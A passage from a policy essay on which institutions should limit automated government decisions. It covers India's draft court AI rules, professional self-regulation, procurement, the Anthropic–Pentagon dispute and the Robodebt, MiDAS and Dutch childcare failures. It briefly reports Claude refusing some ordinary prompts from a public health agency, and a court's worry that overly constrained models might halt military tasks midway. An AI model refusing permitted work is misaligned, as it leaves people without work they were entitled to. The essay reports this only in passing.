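Courts are public bodies too, and judges mostly write their own rules on AI. On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published an unusually detailed draft, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), and took comments until 15 July. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft in late November. They would cover courts and tribunals, including a tribunal that hears benefit appeals, but not the benefits agency.

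India's draft forbids judges to reach any outcome through an algorithm alone. It also bans risk scores for any purpose in court, including deciding bail, predicting reoffending or flight, and assessing a witness's credibility. No authority may relax these bans. Indian judges could therefore not use a score such as COMPAS at all, while a Wisconsin judge may consider a defendant's COMPAS score as long as it does not decide the sentence.

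Outside those bans, the draft favours automation. Courts must presume in favour of responsible adoption, and anyone who refuses to permit a tool must give written reasons. AI may help decide which cases come up first, so it could affect how long people wait without deciding anybody's case. An officer who uses a tool must normally verify its output, but may skip this after recording a reason. A Chief Justice may relax any provision except the absolute bans.

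Judges would also supervise themselves. A new national body would approve systems and set minimum standards for all courts. It would have at least 12 members, six of them judges, and the Chief Justice of India would nominate everyone except a ministry official and a professor at the judges' academy. Litigants would have no reserved seat. Courts would audit their systems "in-house" every year and could not give source code or data to outsiders for an audit elsewhere. A person harmed by a banned use would complain to the court that had used the system.

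The Indian judiciary would therefore be in the same position as the benefits agency, judging a system that it wants to use on its own backlog. Judges have a stronger case than most for regulating themselves, because a government that controlled their software could put pressure on their rulings. But an independent auditor could publish the error rates without having any power over judgments. Lawyers were more wary than the judges, and an association of Supreme Court advocates urged caution in deploying AI in the judicial system, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

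English and Welsh judges work under much looser guidance. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) sets out the main risks and "some suggestions for minimising them". The judiciary issued it on 8 October 2025, replacing a version only six months old. A year later the judiciary stated that AI may support court work but may not replace judges' decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Five judges and a professor drew up informal guidelines for American judges. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) presents them as the working group's consensus, not the ABA's view.

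Suggestions are easy to update when models improve, but they give little help to a litigant who suspects that a judge let a chatbot write the judgment. An absolute ban gives the litigant something to cite, but it stays in place even if a better tool arrives. Prohibitions can also leave judges without guidance on ordinary uses, a complaint that the lawyer Dmitry Shniger made about a joint framework for Quebec's courts, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026).

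### Professions defending their territory

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for control over kinds of work, which he called jurisdictions. For example, clergy, neurologists and psychiatrists claimed in turn to be the right people to treat personal problems. A profession supports its claim with a body of abstract knowledge and makes that claim to lawmakers, to the public and in the workplace. If it cannot keep a whole job for itself, it may let a newcomer work under its supervision, as doctors did with nurses.

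Rules that let AI assist while a professional signs off closely follow this last pattern. They may be good rules, but a profession would want them whether or not they improved decisions, so its support is weak evidence that they do. Pasquale, who defends lawyers' place in the legal system, acknowledges the history of turf battles and accepts that the worse people do a job, the better a robot looks by comparison.

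Research on occupational licensing, where the law lets only qualified people do certain work, gives some idea of the cost. The Obama administration's *Occupational Licensing* (2015) reviewed American studies and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of 11 studies and with better quality in only two of 12. The economist Morris Kleiner and three colleagues (2016) studied a case closer to automation, comparing states with different rules on how much nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) could do without a doctor. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%. They found no sign that the rules affected infant mortality or the cost of malpractice insurance, although neither measure would reveal a small lapse at a check-up.

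Claimants pay nothing for a disability assessment, so an unnecessary doctor's signature would delay their decisions but not cost them money. If a doctor had to spend 20 minutes on each of the 42,000 refusals under threshold B, the benefits agency would need 14,000 hours of doctors' work a year, or about nine doctors, and might have to take them from hospitals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many wrongful refusals the doctors would catch. The medical council has no obvious reason to consider the patients who would wait longer elsewhere.

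Self-interest doesn't explain everything professions do. Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge only for the time they spend instructing an AI tool to draft a document and reviewing the draft. Lawyers concerned only with their incomes would have written a rule that let them charge more. Professionals may also be glad to lose some tasks, especially paperwork.

### The dentists' case

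In February 2015 the US Supreme Court dealt directly with professional self-interest in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*. North Carolina's legislature had created the board to license dentists. Practising dentists, elected by the state's dentists, held six of its eight seats. In the 1990s dentists began to earn good money from whitening teeth. By about 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less, and dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers.

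The board then sent at least 47 official letters telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, many of which warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The state's law on dentistry did not mention whitening. The newcomers left the market, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, charged the board with illegally excluding its rivals.

The board claimed that, as a state agency, it was immune from competition law, which does not normally reach a state's own policies. The Court rejected the claim by six votes to three. A board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates has immunity only when the state actively supervises it. The state's supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market. The mere possibility of state supervision is not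 enough. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board was immune simply because it was a state agency. He also expected it to be hard to determine when practitioners control a board.

Suppose a state medical board controlled by practising doctors orders a software company to stop selling automated disability assessments. Unless an official without a stake in the outcome can overturn the order, the board loses its immunity and the company can sue under competition law. The board might still win, because it may not have broken that law. This rule leaves professionals free to propose limits, but gives a state a strong reason to have somebody else confirm them. California's arrangement, in which judges prompt the bar to revise its guidance, is somewhat similar, although asking for a revision is a much weaker check than reviewing each decision.

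The ruling applies only to American competition law and does not cover a profession's rules for courts. Judges do not compete for customers. They care more about keeping control of their courts and shortening their case lists, and the Indian draft suggests that these interests can lead them to favour automation as easily as to oppose it.

### The person who signs

Defenders of professional bodies can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that a professional duty binds the person who signs a decision. The duty follows her to her next employer and gives her grounds to refuse when a manager tells her to sign faster. No agency directive offers this, because directives bind the agency, and an official who ignores one usually risks only her job.

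A professional duty to review each file properly is useful only if a doctor can refuse to sign without risking her job. Suppose the benefits agency employs three doctors to review its 42,000 refused claims. Together they have about 5,000 hours a year, or seven minutes for each file. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, they can complete 15,000, and the other 27,000 claimants must wait or have their refusals signed by a doctor who has not read their files properly. A doctor who insists on 20 minutes will look slow beside her colleagues, and the agency can replace her.

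In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system to flag claims that did not match its list of approved treatments, and that its doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine treatments. Cigna is a private company, but its doctors held the same licences as doctors who work for governments and still refused claims at this speed.

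Judges have also struggled, though they have more protection than employed doctors. In 2007 the US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, set a goal for each of its appeals judges to decide 500 to 700 cases a year, or roughly one every two and a half to three and a half hours. The judges' association sued in 2013, arguing that the goal was an unlawful quota that interfered with their independence. It also complained that judges under pressure would grant claims they should refuse, because a refusal takes longer to write up. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that civil service law prevented the courts from hearing the dispute.

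A professional body can help by making refusal collective. If a medical council barred its members from signing more than 25 assessments a day, an agency could not replace a doctor who refused to exceed that number with one who would. The ABA's opinion and the medical boards' guidance set no such limit, and telling overworked professionals that they are responsible does not give them more time. Even reviewers who have enough time tend to defer to the machine.

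Many officials who work with automated systems have no professional body. Neither the clerks who typed in Dutch student grant forms nor the Colorado staff who approved wrong decisions had one. In Britain, nurses, physiotherapists and other health professionals assess people for Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for working-age adults, but civil servants make the decision. A health regulator can discipline an assessor who signs a report she did not write, but it has no power over the civil servant who accepts the report or over a system that replaces him.

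Unless a law requires a doctor's judgment, the benefits agency can avoid a medical standard by moving the work to people the standard does not cover. The medical council's influence over the agency therefore depends on the legislature.

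## When the supplier decides

The benefits agency gets its system from a supplier, whose choices apply wherever no other institution has set a limit, until someone at the agency notices and changes them. In those cases the market, which Komesar counted among the institutions to compare, decides by default.

A supplier can limit a system's use by training the model, adding software that monitors it, or writing terms into the contract. The American AI company Anthropic does all three with the commercial version of its model, Claude. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company trains Claude to follow human values, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and makes customers accept a usage policy. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US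 public health agency, was using this version, and Claude refused some prompts from its staff. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Until then, a product built for general customers had limited a public health agency's work in ways no public body had chosen.

Agency staff can read a usage policy, but they can find out how training has shaped a model only by testing it. If the supplier treats its formula as a trade secret, as the maker of COMPAS did in *Loomis*, staff may not be able to inspect the formula.

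### How a purchase hides a policy

Mulligan and Bamberger's central complaint in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) is that agencies often make policy when they buy a machine-learning system, but handle it as a routine purchase. Under administrative law, an agency should have good reasons for its substantive decisions and state them openly. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that agencies do neither when they leave those decisions to a purchasing process.

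The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* describes a sentencing tool that took gender into account. It was unclear whether the state had discussed how the tool should use gender, and the evidence suggested that the state had left that decision to the vendor.

Suppose that among defendants with the same criminal record, 40% of men and 25% of women reoffend, and four in five of these defendants are men. A tool that ignores gender gives them all a risk of 37%, which overstates the women's risk by 12 points. A tool that uses gender is more accurate for both groups, but it rates a man as more dangerous than a woman with an identical record. Legislators could reasonably disagree about which tool is fairer, and a software company has no special authority to decide.

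The benefits agency could make the same mistake when it invites bids. If it gives most marks for overall accuracy, a supplier who wants the contract will offer threshold B rather than A, although B wrongly refuses twice as many entitled people. If the agency also pays the supplier a share of any savings, the supplier has another reason to prefer B, because B leads to 58,000 awards a year and A to 62,200. Whoever wrote the marking scheme has in effect judged, probably without realising it, that a wrongful refusal is less than a third worse than a wrongful payment.

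Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such purchases as policymaking. Agencies would need enough technical expertise to question the supplier. They would also need what the two scholars call contestable design, which exposes the settings that involve value judgments and lets people keep adjusting the system after launch. Their choices would have to be visible enough for the public and elected politicians to respond. The benefits agency could ask each bidder for error rates at several thresholds, publish them, invite comments and then explain its choice.

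This would slow a purchase down, and Mulligan and Bamberger do not think every technology purchase needs it. An agency can buy a word processor in the ordinary way. But purchasing officials must then recognise which systems contain policy choices, which they tend to miss. Some purchases may also escape review. A council that accepts a free trial, or a new feature in software it already uses, may never write a specification. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* asks how local governments can oversee AI that arrives outside the usual bidding process, and who in a local government has the capacity and leverage to manage the risks.

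Agencies can also use contracts to hold algorithms to account, the subject of a 2021 article by Cary Coglianese and Erik Lampmann reviewed on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. An agency can make disclosure a condition of the sale, so a supplier who wants to keep its formula from claimants and judges has to say so before it is paid. This requires no new statute, but an agency that mainly wants a shorter queue may not ask for disclosure.

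### What the US government asks for

In April 2025 OMB issued M-25-22, on how agencies buy AI, alongside M-25-21, on how they use it. Among other things, M-25-22 tells agencies to write these terms into contracts:

- The supplier may not use the agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.
- The agency must be able to move its data and models elsewhere, so that it does not become dependent on one supplier.
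- The agency must be able to test and monitor the system during the contract, and to carry out the minimum practices in M-25-21 if the system is high-impact.
- The supplier should notify the agency before adding new AI features.

The last term, notice of a new model version, helps the benefits agency because a new version can change the rule for every claimant. But notice does not give the agency a veto, and these terms do not settle who chooses the threshold.

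M-25-22 does not cover national security systems. For those, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that all his department's contracts for AI services must include an "any lawful use" provision. A supplier who accepts it gives up the power to restrict lawful uses. If the benefits agency's contract had such a term, the supplier could not forbid the agency to refuse claims automatically. Statutes, regulations and court rulings would still apply, but the agency would decide anything they did not cover.

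### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic would not fully accept that provision. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than for ordinary customers. It allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically, because it could not see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model after deployment.

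In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified keeping them by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department then formally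 designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes, and on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* opens with each side's view of who should set such limits. Anthropic insisted that the government agree not to use Claude for the two purposes, while the department said that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and said that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the military's future. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. He said Anthropic's limits came from understanding how its models behave and fail, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

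Hegseth claimed legitimacy and Amodei claimed expertise, and both claims have some force. The President is elected, but Congress had not voted to allow the uses in dispute, and the "any lawful use" provision left the department to decide wherever the law set no rule. Anthropic's expertise supports its limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance. An AI company is well placed to know whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets, but legislatures and courts should decide how far a state may watch its citizens.

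The two sides also disagreed about the extent of Anthropic's role. The department's negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If so, the company could have become involved in the middle of an operation, which is harder to defend than a fixed limit that both sides know in advance. The judge in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

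### What the courts decided

That judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. Her main grounds were:

1. The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
2. The government gave Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond before blacklisting it, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
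3. The statute covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. Openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage.
4. Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures, as the statute requires, and the risk assessment came from the wrong official.
5. The designation was arbitrary, and the stated reasons looked like a pretext. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

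Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling was about retaliation, procedure and the meaning of one statute. She did not decide whether Anthropic or the government should set limits on military AI.

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, heard the challenge to the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation and warned against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to treat the company as a risk because of its restrictions,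 and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

The majority's worry does not necessarily conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. A model could refuse a task halfway through because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening, much as Claude refused some of the public health agency's prompts. But the department tests each model before use, including on realistic tasks, so it can look for such refusals. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested at the May hearing that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier were enough to justify the decision.

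This ruling comes closer than Lin's to answering which institution should decide. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. A legal process theorist would recognise the argument, because the judges deferred to the official they thought better placed to weigh military risk. But they decided only that Hegseth had stayed within his legal powers, not whether he had drawn the line in the right place.

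Neither case is necessarily over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's preliminary order of March. When she ruled in August, that appeal was on hold until the Washington court decided.

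### Suppliers on the three criteria

Suppliers know how they trained a model, where it tends to fail, and which faults recur across many customers. They know much less about benefits law or claimants' lives. They may also know little about how their system performs in use. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Defense Department asked Claude to do.

A supplier can also change a default setting for every customer in a day, while a legislature may need years to act. But the supplier can drop a safeguard just as quickly, and its customers may not find out. How freely it can change its terms depends on the contract and the buyer. The Defense Department controls when it installs a new version of Claude, but a small council that uses an online service may have to accept whatever version the supplier provides.

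Suppliers are weakest on legitimacy. Nobody elected them, they owe claimants no hearing or reasons, and their executives answer to owners who may profit from more automation. Anthropic's two restrictions may have been wise, but voters could not have removed Amodei over unwise ones. The contract also gave the public no say in a decision about surveillance that could affect every American.

### Refusing to sell

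The best argument for giving suppliers some say is that they can refuse to sell. Suppose a government with a secure majority wants to refuse claims automatically, the regulator answers to the same ministers, and the courts will not hear a case until thousands of people have lost their income. A supplier whose own tests show that the system misreads illnesses that come and go could decline to sell it for that purpose. It could do so before anyone was harmed, without a lawsuit or a parliamentary majority.

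Refusing to sell also requires less legitimacy than setting policy. A supplier who refuses does not choose a threshold for anyone, and the agency can carry on with officials or buy from someone else, so a single refusal often achieves little. If five suppliers could do the job and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3% of the time, compared with 25% if there were two suppliers. Refusal is therefore most effective where there are few suppliers, which is also where agencies are least able to escape a supplier's other choices.

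Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. Its rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the department was cutting ties with Anthropic. Still, Anthropic's refusal made public a negotiation that would otherwise have stayed private. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If workers across the industry refused together, a government would find them harder to replace, just as it would find doctors harder to replace if a medical council limited what all of them could sign.

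A refusal can also be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and few suppliers could survive a loss that large. In its request for a rehearing, the company argues that the September ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A government is entitled to take its business elsewhere, and even Lin's ruling allows that. But if it can also stop a supplier from selling to others, only the largest or most stubborn companies will refuse.

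The power to refuse becomes more dangerous once an agency depends on the supplier. If the benefits agency had kept only 10 of its 60 officials, a supplier that withdrew its system could leave most of the 100,000 yearly claimants without a decision. The agency would then have to accept whatever terms the supplier set. It could protect itself by keeping enough trained officials to do the work or by having a second system ready. The Defense Department had not done this by February, when Trump told agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave the department six months to replace it.

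## How three failed systems were found and stopped

There is a plausible case for giving any of several institutions, including the supplier, the power to limit automation. Three failed welfare schemes show how some of these institutions behaved in practice. Australia's Robodebt raised false debts against benefit recipients, Michigan's MiDAS accused unemployed people of fraud, and the Dutch tax authority demanded ruinous repayments from parents who had claimed childcare benefit. Inquiries, auditors and courts later worked out who knew about the faults and when.

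None of the three used a modern AI model. Robodebt and MiDAS compared records and applied fixed rules to the differences. The Dutch authority had a statistical model that learned from past cases, but used it only to help choose whom to investigate.

### Robodebt

In Australia, a person's benefit depends on what they earn each fortnight, but employers reported only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Anyone who could not explain the difference received a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

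Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, claims benefit for the other half and truthfully declares no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. Robodebt would treat her as having hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. If earnings of A$500 cut the benefit by A$200, she would be billed for A$2,600 that she did not owe.

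The royal commission described Robodebt's software as a system of business rules that could perform only a few defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 files a year by hand and asked employers for details when they needed them. Under Robodebt, the government planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years and left recipients to prove the figures wrong. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the payments department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

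The Department of Human Services made the payments, and the Department of Social Services looked after policy and the law. In late 2014 the policy department's lawyers advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the payments department found in the same year that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff worked out by hand.

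In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation, and on 20 February he told them to develop it. By 3 March the draft Cabinet paper no longer mentioned averaging and said no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March. The royal commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official in the payments department had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the policy department while the two departments prepared the paper. It cleared Morrison and three officials of corrupt conduct.

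The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the first pilot to April 2015. Parliament never voted on income averaging. The commission thought a bill to change people's past entitlements would certainly have met opposition in Parliament, so by not seeking legislation, officials also avoided the institution most likely to object.

The online system went into full use in September 2016 and sent out 20,000 notices a week. By December, newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and the country's main welfare organisation had written to the minister explaining how averaging caused them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The policy department then obtained a new opinion from one of its lawyers, who cited no legislation or case law and said that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The royal commission found that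 this opinion was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer.

Officials first showed the Ombudsman only the new opinion. When he asked for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading him. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system met the legal requirements, and ministers cited his report against their critics from then on. According to the Australian Government, most of the people affected became targets after early 2017.

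Tribunal rulings had little more effect than the 2014 advice. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not lawfully establish a debt, and he ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department followed the tribunal's orders for the people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal the rulings. An appeal could have led to a published judgment, whereas the tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and did not publish its decisions.

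In July 2017 the barrister Peter Hanks warned a conference of administrative lawyers that averaging was unlawful, and a department lawyer passed a summary to the head of the department, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In August 2018 a private law firm sent the policy department a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and nobody asked the firm to finish it.

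Two recipients finally forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful by suing in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, who advised in September that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case, and the court made a declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 a minister announced the end of debts based only on averaging.

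The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of these debts. It repaid the money and in 2021 settled a class action for a further A$112 million. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants had never seen, and lawyers reopened the case. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. People who had paid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS. The administrator expects to finish the individual payments in July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

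### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013 under Governor Rick Snyder. The system cost US$47 million, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. When a claimant's statements conflicted with an employer's records, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire and, if it got no satisfactory answer, recorded a finding of fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread someone's wages over weeks they had not worked.

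The agency already had the legal power to penalise intentional misrepresentation. But intention depends on what a person knew, and a mismatch between two records cannot show that. The penalty was four times the overpayment and was added to it, so someone wrongly accused over a US$1,000 payment owed US$5,000, which the agency could take from wages and tax refunds.

A state audit may have encouraged the agency to be harsh. In 2011 Michigan's Auditor General estimated that mistakes and missed fraud at the agency had cost US$260 million, according to Michigan Public (2011). Such a finding gives an agency good reason to want a system that misses very little, and less reason to count the innocent people the system accuses.

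Officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before August 2015, according to agency records described in Government Technology. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that something had gone wrong when it moved its records from a 30-year-old mainframe. In spring 2015 claimants sued in federal court, and the local television station FOX 17 ran a series of reports on false accusations. In August the agency stopped issuing fraud findings that no employee had checked. The Auditor General was preparing a critical report at the time, so it is hard to tell whether the lawsuit, the press or the audit prompted the change.

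The auditor later found that only 8% of appeals had upheld the fraud finding, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so the error rate across all cases could have been lower than that figure suggests. But Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the agency then reviewed some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found that 93% of those it reviewed were wrong.

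The agency also reviewed about 28,000 more cases from the same period. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that about 47.5% of the cases reviewed that year had been reversed. Staff had taken some part in many of these cases. Their involvement may have halved the error rate, but nearly half the determinations were still reversed, which fits the research on human oversight.

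State legislators were slow to see a problem. In December 2016 they voted to help balance the budget with US$10 million from a fund made up mostly of fraud fines, which had grown from US$3.1 million to US$155 million since 2011. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people whose money the agency had seized to sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million. That would be about US$1,000 for each of the 20,000 or more people the agency had falsely accused, but only some of them shared in the settlement.

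### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the account afterwards. The tax authority, which runs the benefit, made parents repay the benefit for the entire year if they could not prove that they had paid their full share. If childcare cost €10,000 and the benefit covered €8,000, a parent who could show payments of only €1,500 towards her €2,000 share had to repay all €8,000.

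From 2013 the authority used a risk model to score applications, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and staff checked those with the highest scores. This was the most advanced software of the three, but it decided the least, because officials made the demands for repayment. The rule that ruined families came from how officials read a 2005 Act that had no hardship clause.

Unlike Robodebt, the strict approach had the support of the country's highest administrative court. The Council of State upheld it from 2011 until October 2019 and has since said it regrets changing course so late, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. Parents who sued in those years lost, though independent judges heard their cases and gave reasons. In 2019 the court decided that the authority could weigh a family's circumstances, although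 the Act had not changed.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and Parliament did not see the memo until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 parents in a report and also recommended compensation, but the authority did not change its general approach. In a debate recorded by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch upper house, a member of parliament later listed the Council of State, the Ombudsman and the Palmen memo among the warnings that went unheeded. The Council of State could give such a warning as the government's adviser on legislation while upholding the strict rule as a court.

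The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each of them at least €30,000, with more for larger losses. In its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), a parliamentary inquiry, the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, blamed all three branches of government. According to the broadcaster EO, this included the House of Representatives, which had set up the inquiry.

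### Months from start to stop

The table uses the first documented warning from anyone inside or outside government. Its figures for Robodebt start from the April 2015 pilot, and those for the Dutch scheme start from 2011, when the Council of State began to uphold the strict rule. The source for 2011 gives no month, so the Dutch figures are ranges.

| | Start to first warning | Who gave it | Warning to stop | Who stopped it |
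|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 4 months before the start | Policy department's lawyers | About 59 months | Minister, after two court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice |
| MiDAS | 10 months at most | Agency staff or data (unclear) | At least 12 months | The agency, during an audit and a lawsuit |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 63 to 74 months | Tax authority's own lawyer | 31 months | Council of State |

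The results change if only public warnings count. Robodebt's first public warning came in the newspaper reports of December 2016, 20 months after the scheme started, and the scheme lasted another 35 months. MiDAS ended about four months after the lawsuit and the television reports. The Dutch approach lasted 26 months after the Ombudsman's report. On either count the Michigan agency stopped soonest. It could also fix the fault most cheaply, by having employees check each accusation while it kept using the software.

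The delays in Australia and the Netherlands are more worrying than the one in Michigan, because they came after competent people had put the central objection in writing. Better monitoring of error rates would have helped in Michigan but added little in Australia, where the department knew before the launch that averaging usually gave the wrong amount.

Robodebt ran for 55 months in all, almost exactly as long as the South African grant applicants waited for their first ruling.

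### How the institutions performed

The agencies performed worst in these cases, but they also employed the people who saw the problem first. The Australian policy lawyers and Sandra Palmen had the expertise that is supposed to justify leaving such decisions to agencies, but they lacked the power to stop a scheme their superiors wanted. Two critics later gained power. Palmen joined the Dutch government in 2024 as the minister responsible for compensating the parents, and Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who had exposed MiDAS, became head of the Michigan agency in 2019, according to Bridge Michigan.

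Courts did well in Australia once a case reached them, and badly in the Netherlands. The Australian tribunal reached the right answer 32 months before the scheme ended, but an unpublished ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. The department could also end a case by cancelling the debt. The Dutch judges faced neither obstacle, but the Council of State ruled against parents, in decisions that hundreds of other parents could have read.

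Legislatures were weak at preventing harm. Australian ministers bypassed parliament, Michigan's legislators spent some of the money from the fines, and Dutch legislators had passed the Act without a hardship clause. Legislatures and elections did more after the harm was done. The Dutch parliament investigated its own role along with everyone else's. In Australia, the royal commission followed a change of government in 2022, and compensation rose from A$112 million to A$587 million because of the documents it uncovered.

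Independent overseers also responded differently. The Dutch Ombudsman criticised the tax authority, while the Australian Ombudsman approved an unlawful scheme, partly because officials gave him a false account. However, he had the 2014 opinion before he reported. The royal commission called the department's explanation unconvincing and noted that he still decided not to question the legality of averaging.

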